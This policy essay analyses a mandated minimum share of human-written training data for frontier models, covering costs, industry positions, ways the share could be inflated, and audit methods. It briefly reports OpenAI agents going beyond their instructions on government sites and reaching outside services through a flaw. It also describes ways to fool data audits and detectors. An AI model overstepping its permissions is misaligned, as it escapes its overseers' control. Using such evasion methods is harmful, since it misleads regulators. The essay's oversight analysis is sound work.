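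In September OpenAI again announced a pause in training, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which also reports that experimental models had used a flaw to reach outside services. During the pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

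OpenAI had also discussed a conditional pause. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary one with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). At the time, OpenAI had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription because it was short of computing power, so slower training may also have appealed to it for commercial reasons.

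Anthropic's latest steps are different because no incident prompted them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls them voluntary and unilateral. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the other commitment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

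| Measure | Unilateral or conditional | Prompted by an incident? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards (2023) | Unilateral | No | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's weapons safeguards (May 2025) | Unilateral | No | Kept |
| Anthropic's further commitments (February 2026) | Conditional on competitors | No | Still in the policy in July 2026 |
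| OpenAI's training pause (August 2026) | Unilateral | Yes | Ended |
| Altman's idea of a joint pause (September 2026) | Conditional on competitors | Partly | No joint pause followed that month |
| OpenAI's training pause (September 2026) | Unilateral | Yes | Ended after 11 days |
| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks (November 2026) | Unilateral | No | Due to end in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait (November 2026) | Unilateral, as an experiment | No | Just begun |

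### What the voluntary steps cost

Amodei describes a six-week delay as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay probably slows progress by far less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an AI Futures Project forecast that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the pretraining run is delayed.

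The 14-day wait would slow progress more if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over the research. The same forecasters estimate that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström, who wants development to stop, compares Anthropic's offer to driving towards a precipice in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

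These figures give a rough idea of how large a floor a developer might adopt alone. An 80 percent floor on general text would set a developer back by less than three weeks, by the earlier estimates, which is within the range Anthropic has already volunteered. A 90 percent floor on mediocre text would mean a delay of roughly five to eleven weeks, which exceeds that range. The comparison is loose because the floor estimates are about pretraining progress, while the forecasts are about when AI will reach certain abilities. A floor would also be permanent, whereas Anthropic can end its experiment at any time.

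Even a developer that delays alone may lose less ground than it appears to. RogerDearnaley points out that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn, so Anthropic risked less by slowing down then. Archimedes, another commenter on the same post, asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for post-training anyway.

Amodei's own account of competition is more hopeful. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. In the two-developer game, a reputation worth 1 would cut the gain from cheating from 2 to 1. This "Race to the Top" could support a human floor too, but only if recruits and customers could see that a developer was keeping to it. They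 can see a delayed release fairly easily, but are much less likely to see what went into a training run.

### Who would resist a floor

Developers that rely heavily on reinforcement learning would have good reason to oppose a minimum share of human-written tokens in that stage, because the model writes nearly all the tokens there. Cursor, which by one estimate used about 85 percent of a model's computing for post-training, would be among the most affected. The same companies might hardly object if the minimum applied to problems or ratings instead. Much of the argument would therefore be over what to count, and developers would probably call for a unit under which their existing methods already comply.

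Makers of open models would resist for another reason. Many of them use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to get cheaply what the stronger model's developer spent heavily on. K2-Horizon's smaller models would fail a high floor on the share of human tokens in pretraining, and a wholly synthetic corpus like SYNTH would fail any such floor. But a pretraining floor would not restrict the most efficient kind of distillation. Du and colleagues greatly improved a model's mathematics with at most a few dozen solutions from a reasoning model, far too few to affect a count of pretraining tokens. To prevent this, a regulator would have to apply the floor to the solutions used in post-training, where it would reduce capability most.

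Companies outside the regulator's reach could still use as much synthetic data as they liked while a national floor slowed their competitors, so they would have no need to resist it. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A floor that delayed American developers by 2.6 months, the upper estimate for 90 percent on mediocre text, would use up between a fifth and a little over two fifths of that lead. It would be hard to win support for this in Washington. Condon reports that when President Trump was asked about AI safety in September 2026, he replied that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. A government could apply the floor to every model sold in its market, including foreign ones, but that would not bind a company that used its best models only internally or sold them elsewhere.

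### Who would gain

A legal floor would create demand for human text, which would benefit publishers, forum owners and others with large archives, particularly if their material dates from before model-written text became common. Their bargaining power would depend on how hard the floor was to meet. An archive owner can charge at most what the text saves the developer, which is close to nothing while the developer can comply by training on its existing human text a second time. Once further repetition stops helping, the same archive could become very valuable.

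AI companies that own large platforms or serve many users would also have a large supply of human data. People type enormous numbers of questions, corrections and complaints into chatbots, and all of that could count. A new company would have no such supply.

Data vendors would gain most from a rule that required new work. In the imaginary run described earlier, a floor of 80 percent on problems and ratings would let vendors sell at most $7.5 million of extra ratings, less than one percent of Surge AI's revenue in 2024. If developers had to fill a floor of 10 percent on reinforcement learning tokens with new writing, vendors would take in about $26 billion from a single run. Vendors would therefore have a strong interest in keeping old text from counting toward the floor, and developers would have an equally strong interest in the opposite rule.

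### The case for a common rule

If every developer must reserve the same minimum share of training for human data, none falls behind the others by complying. The prize arrives somewhat later and the products are somewhat weaker, but in a game with two developers, each still has a 50 percent chance of winning. The remaining problem is cheating, and a government can impose penalties that a voluntary agreement cannot.

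Many people inside the industry accept this general argument. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, along with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. Anthropic's policy favours having third parties oversee all relevant developers and having countries harmonise their standards.

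None of these documents proposes a human floor, and no leading developer appears to have taken a public position on limiting synthetic data. Amodei's legislative outline comes closest, since it would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Depending on how regulators interpret it, this rule could stop the newest model from writing training data during that period. It would not limit how much an older model wrote, so a successor could still learn mostly from synthetic text. In the same outline, Amodei counts using models to write code for filtering training data among the "mundane and unremarkable" things that AI companies have done for years. Pope and his co-authors gave a model cleaning its successor's data as a main example of how bias could grow.

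Developers' use of synthetic data is a better guide to their likely attitude. Cohere weighted its mathematics training heavily towards synthetic data, and Anthropic has used examples written by Claude to improve Claude's conduct. A company that finds synthetic data better for both capability and alignment would want strong evidence before agreeing to limit its use.

Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, because he expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. A human floor would raise the same problem only if it slowed developers substantially. A country could impose a floor that delayed its developers by two weeks without a treaty, but a floor that delayed them by a year would probably require one.

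### Regulatory capture

Critics of AI regulation often suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to keep out competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought this accusation. The same accusation could be justified against a human floor. An established developer might already hold licences for large archives, and a rule against training on model outputs would protect it from smaller companies that distil its models. The cost of auditing a training corpus would also be harder for a small company to bear than for a large one.

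The charge that companies would support a mandated share to hold back rivals is stronger for some versions of the rule than for others. A token floor in pretraining would hurt open developers who depend on distillation, so support for it from a company with a large archive of human data should attract suspicion. A token floor in reinforcement learning would hurt the leading developers themselves, so they would be foolish to propose it to hold back rivals. A floor on ratings would be cheap for any company able to train a frontier model.

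Exempting small training runs would reduce the problem. Anthropic's policy recommends that regulators avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily when deciding whom to cover. But an exemption based on computing power would also cover small models distilled from large ones, and a large company could use an exempt model to write or select data for its next big run. The rule would have to track where the data came from as well as the size of the run, which would make it more expensive to enforce and give companies with large legal teams a further advantage.

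## How could a human share be eroded, and could outsiders tell?

A developer can report a human share of 30 percent when the true share is below 15 percent. Competition gives developers a reason to cheat, but most of the ways this can happen involve no lying. If a developer opened its records, outsiders could check fairly well how much text from before 2023 went into a model. They have no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI wrote newer text or gave a rating, and token counts don't measure how much the human data shaped the model.

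### Rewrites and repeats

The easiest way to raise a human share is to count rewrites as human. *Recycling the Web* (2025), for example, describes using a model to improve web pages that a quality filter rejected. A developer could call the results cleaned-up human pages. That label is false under a rule that defines rewrites as synthetic, and the developer presumably knows it. If the rule doesn't cover rewrites, the developer is only choosing a convenient interpretation.

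Even a strict definition of human data leaves some cases unclear, because people use models to fix grammar, translate and reformat. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even light editing by a model can change a text's meaning and voice. A regulator would have to draw a line somewhere between a spelling check and a rewrite, and a lot of text would be close to that line.

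If the rule counts every pass, repeating human text raises the human share without adding new authors or ideas. Developers can do this without intending to inflate the share, since they repeat good text anyway. A regulator could prevent most of this inflation by counting only the first few passes.

### Web pages that models wrote

A developer can fill its quota with fresh web pages in good faith and still take in a lot of model-written text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies many training sets. They estimate that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, and that the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

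Other estimates differ widely. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* also uses Common Crawl, and ChannelNews reports Pew's figure for all sampled pages in *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues looked at new websites in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), and The Decoder summarises their results in *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The company Graphite counted new articles, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

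| Study | What the researchers counted | Share with model-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
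| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half, mainly model-written |

Pew estimates that 10 percent of English pages are model-written, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 33 percent, although both used the same archive and main detector a month apart. Visokay and colleagues correct for pages the detector misses, but that explains only part of the gap. If the detector catches 72 percent of model-written pages, the same correction would raise Pew's 10 percent to at most 14 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from where each team set the detector's threshold and which pages they counted. Pew's other, higher figure has a separate weakness, since only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date.

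The source of the pages matters a great deal. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 29.5 percent for .com addresses but only about 6 percent for .edu and .gov. A careful developer could therefore keep most model-written text out by choosing its sources. (These are shares of pages, some only partly model-written, so the share of tokens may be lower.)

Ordinary quality filters are a poor substitute for that choice. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of machine-made nonsense. The paper found one in FineWeb, a widely used training corpus, whose language filter had rated the nonsense as English with 98.5 percent confidence. FineWeb's filters keep only about 3 percent of the archived maze pages. But when the researchers ran deliberately defective code from another tool through the filters of a code corpus, 93.6 percent of it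 survived. Fluent model-written prose has even fewer flaws for a quality filter to detect.

The safest remedy is the pre-2023 cutoff that Roberts and colleagues used. But if the floor lasted for years, the model would learn about everything since 2022 from text of uncertain authorship.

### Contractors and vendors

People paid to produce new human data may use models to do it. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, including 100 who had paid people online for written answers. Of these, 44 had noticed workers using models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 percent had, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a study in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a platform for hiring such workers, admitted using models for open-ended questions.

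Only five of the 44 had used automatic detectors. Most relied on signs such as a typical AI style or very fast answers. Twenty-five removed the suspect answers, while six kept at least some of them without special treatment. Most respondents were academics, so AI companies may check more carefully, but 38 of the 100 had collected answers to train models. Nine of the 155 people who answered the survey itself said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

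The worst reports come from the commercial data trade in China. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (roughly "The Hidden World of Large-Model Data", 2026) describes an order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. The developer budgeted 50 yuan for each, but the students who did the work got 1.5 to 3 yuan after several layers of subcontractors took their cut. Buyers usually checked 3 to 5 percent of a delivery, so vendors polished the first 5 percent and filled in the rest with a script.

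If 30 percent of a developer's finetuning examples came from an order like this, the real human share would be 1.5 percent. This extreme case comes from a trade press article, much of which relies on other outlets and unnamed insiders. The article also cites Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher, who says that most small data start-ups sell almost nothing but synthetic data, which someone glances at before delivery. Others have used large numbers of accounts to run leading models and sold the models' written reasoning as a premium product. Some buyers probably know what they are getting.

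In this case, the worker or the vendor intends the deception. The developer may be a victim, or may prefer not to ask. A rule that made developers liable for their suppliers' false labels would at least give them a reason to check a random sample of each delivery instead of the first items.

### A model that chooses the human data

Developers increasingly use models to choose which human pages to keep. *Recycling the Web* describes one common method, in which a language model grades a sample of pages for educational value and a simpler program, trained on those grades, scores the whole collection. People wrote nearly all of FineWeb-Edu, which was built this way, but a model's grades determined which of their pages were included.

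That taste may favour text by other models. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that two Llama models used as judges started with a strong bias against human-written summaries. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) studied search models, which pick out documents that fit a query. One strongly favoured human passages after training on human text, but favoured model-written passages after training on a model-written version of the same collection.

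If models wrote a third of a pool of web pages and the filter kept model-written pages at twice the rate of human ones, half of the pages that passed would be model-written, even if nobody meant to add synthetic data. Neither study tested filters for pretraining data, so the factor of two is only an illustration. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* also found that training the judges on human data reduced their bias, which suggests a partial remedy.

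### Position and stage

Developers can also put human data where it has little effect. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that some parts of training, such as the end, may be especially influential. A developer might start with human web text and finish with model-written reasoning simply because that order gives the best model. A dishonest developer could run human text through the model without updating its parameters, so that the tokens appear in the log but don't change the model.

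Small amounts of model-written text can link one generation of models to the next. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, says in a footnote that early supervised training used transcripts from earlier models, which had been trained in a similar way on even earlier ones. Anthropic mentions this because habits of reasoning may pass from one model to the next. A stage like that would barely change the human share of the whole run's tokens.

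A floor that covers only pretraining also weakens as developers shift compute to reinforcement learning, which they are doing for unrelated reasons. Suppose human text makes up 30 percent of pretraining and no part of any other stage. If pretraining falls from 90 to 15 percent of total compute, the share of compute spent on human text falls from 27 to 4.5 percent, even though the developer has followed the rule throughout.

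### From 30 percent to 14

Several of these routes can work together. Take a pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens whose developer reports 3 trillion human ones. Of these, 0.9 trillion are rewrites. The other 2.1 trillion come from reading a collection of recent English web pages four times, and models wrote a third of that collection, in line with the estimate by Visokay and colleagues. (This treats every page with model-written text as wholly model-written, so it overstates the loss somewhat.)

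| What counts as human | Human tokens | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the developer reports | 3.0 trillion | 30% |
| The same, without rewrites | 2.1 trillion | 21% |
| Also without model-written web pages | 1.4 trillion | 14% |
| Also counting each text only once | 0.35 trillion | 4% of distinct tokens |

If the developer then uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the human share falls from 14 percent of pretraining compute to 7 percent of compute for the whole run.

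If a developer reports a human share of 30 percent but the true share is 14 percent, the floor could fail. In the toy model described earlier, where each generation exaggerates its inherited bias by a fifth, a true share of 30 percent holds the bias at about six units. At 14 percent, which is below the model's threshold of about 17 percent, the bias grows without limit.

| Route | Does it need intent? | Records that would reveal it |
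|---|---|---|
| Counting rewrites as human | Only if the rule clearly forbids it | Each document's source, and logs of the developer's rewriting |
| Model-written web pages | No | Date when a public archive first captured the page |
| Contractors who use models | Yes, by the worker or vendor | Drafts, timings and other traces of the work |
| Repeating a small human set | No | Number of passes over each source |
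| Placing human data where it does little | No | Order of the data and settings at each step |
| Letting a model select the human data | No | The filter, and a sample of what it rejected |
| Moving computing to other stages | No | Computing used in each stage |

### Training rules broken by accident

Developers also break their own training rules without noticing. Anthropic tries to keep a model's written reasoning out of the programs that score the model, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave things out. In the same risk update, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to these programs in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

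Redwood Research counts this as at least the second independent accident of its kind at Anthropic, and argues that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught it. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, a check of 100 random episodes would miss the fault only about 1 time in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). But the earlier error affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, concentrated near the end of training, so a check of 100 random samples would have missed it at least 99 times out of 100.

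A minimum human share would be at least as easy to breach this way. One mislabelled folder of rewrites could change the share by several percentage points without causing any obvious fault in the model. Outsiders know about Anthropic's errors only because Anthropic reported them.

### What text detectors can do

An outsider who has the training text but not its history must rely on detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a passage. They work better on a whole corpus than on a single page, because an auditor can correct for their average errors. If *f* is the share of pages flagged, *a* the share of human pages flagged by mistake and *s* the share of model-written pages caught, the true share is

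p = (f − a) / (s − a)

Visokay and colleagues measured these error rates for Pangram's open detector. It wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, although they had set it to flag 1 percent of human text in benchmarks. It caught 72 percent of the model-written texts in one large English benchmark. If it flags 18 percent of a developer's supposedly human corpus, the formula gives a model-written share of 20 percent. But it caught between 66 and 100 percent of model-written texts across benchmarks, so the estimate could be anywhere from 22 down to 14 percent. This is precise enough to expose a supposedly human corpus that is mostly synthetic, but not precise enough to show whether a developer is just above or below a floor.

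Model-written text is harder to detect in languages other than English. The open detector caught only 36 percent of it, compared with 71 percent for Pangram's commercial version. The commercial version flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. A flag from the best detector is therefore strong evidence that a model was involved, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that a person wrote the text.

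All these figures come from text that nobody had disguised to pass a particular audit. Velutharambath and colleagues cite studies in which detectors got much worse after paraphrasing. *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks* (2025) shows that some detectors may rely on very few features of a text. One classifier was right 99.9 percent of the time on ordinary samples, but only 12.1 percent on human texts that the researchers had altered to mislead it. A developer could likewise delete the tell-tale words from synthetic text to make it pass as human.

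*SynthSentry* (2026) assumes that any large web crawl contains an unknown amount of model-written text. It proposes scoring a whole corpus before training, and testing the score on text from model families that the detector has not seen. This is the right test for a regulator because a developer can always generate text with an unreleased model.

Ratings leave no text to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, compare workers' ratings with each other after allowing for what a model would answer. Suppose a model prefers answer A in 60 of 100 comparisons. Two honest raters will disagree with the model on some of those 60, and often on the same ones, because both have noticed the same flaw. Raters who copy the model or click at random don't share this pattern of disagreement, so they score close to zero.

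The method worked well in simulations of simple cheating, where a worker copies the model on some items and answers honestly on others. The auditor needs answers from a model similar to the one the worker copied. A worker who forms a real opinion and then blends it with the model's answer is much harder to catch, and Zhang and colleagues say detecting this may require checking a substantial number of answers against the truth.

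### Dated archives and proofs of training

For old text, a record of where it came from is more reliable than an AI-text detector. Common Crawl has archived web pages since 2008, so a developer can show that a document matches a copy captured before 2023. A match is strong evidence that a person wrote the document, because very little model-written text was online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

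The developer must also show that it trained on those documents. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to do this, called proof of training data. The developer commits to a record of the run, including the data in order, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. A verifier reruns a few stretches of training and checks that each one leads from one saved copy to the next. A model is also unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. The verifier can check for this effect, which will be missing if the record lists human text that the model never saw.

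A verifier can save computing by rerunning only a random sample of the training run. Suppose the record divides a run into 1,000 stretches and the developer has falsified 100 of them. A verifier who reruns 30 at random has a 96 percent chance of hitting at least one false stretch, using about 3 percent of the original computing. If only 10 are false, the chance falls to 26 percent. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested their protocols on small language models and acknowledged that small secret additions of data are hard to detect.

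An auditor who reruns the training may get a different result even if the trainer was honest, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer records certain rounding decisions so that an auditor can reproduce the run exactly. The paper demonstrates this on a small GPT-2 model, far below frontier scale.

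These proofs show which files a developer used, but not who wrote them. Together with a dated archive, they could verify a minimum share of pre-2023 text. They would help much less with new writing, ratings or expert work, where someone would have to record people doing the work. Those records could also be forged, and many workers would object to software that logs every keystroke.

### What disclosure laws require

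Current disclosure laws require developers to say whether they used synthetic data but not how much. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template has them state whether they generated synthetic data for training, or had others do so, and which models produced it. They report the total amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A corpus of 5 trillion tokens falls in that band whether people wrote 5 percent of it or 95 percent. Model-written pages that the developer scraped would appear under web data.

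California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of the datasets used to develop their generative AI systems. Developers must state whether they used synthetic data generation, and may explain what they needed it for. They must also give the number of data points, but general ranges are allowed. Neither law requires developers to disclose the human share at each training stage or the number of passes over each source, and neither requires an outside check of what they report.

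Even if a developer filled in both documents honestly and completely, a regulator might be unable to tell whether it met a floor of 30 percent. The documents would still help a little, because any denial of using synthetic data would be public, and a leaked record or a former employee could contradict it.

### Inspectors inside the company

People with access to the company's own records could check far more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, were getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them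 to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evidence is harder for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was able to disclose the redactions.

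A report on training data would probably face the same limits, since Anthropic gives training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. The public might learn that inspectors had confirmed a human share of 30 percent, but not see how they counted it. That might be enough for a minimum share if people trusted the inspectors.

The critic SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is the most serious for a floor on the human share, because a developer that was failing to meet the floor could end the arrangement. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would not have that problem.

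Nothing published so far shows METR auditing the make-up of a training set. But Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, which Gyges quotes, covers training pipelines as well as finished models, so such an audit would fit the role. To measure a human share of about 30 percent to within five percentage points, inspectors would have to trace only about 320 randomly chosen passages to their origin. Passages whose origin nobody recorded would be the hardest to trace.

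### Measuring influence

Even if inspectors counted the human data exactly, they would not know how it affected the model. The small set of advice examples in *Teaching Claude Why* showed that a dataset's influence can be far out of proportion to its size. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) likewise argues for judging synthetic data by its effect on learning as well as its surface quality.

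The most direct test is to train two models that differ only in their human data and compare them. Some developers already run similar comparisons on purchased data, using benchmark scores. Inspectors could ask for a version that measures conduct instead, repeated over several generations of small models. This would take a lot of computing, and the results might not apply to a frontier model. Developers and inspectors would also have to agree on how to measure drift in a model's values.
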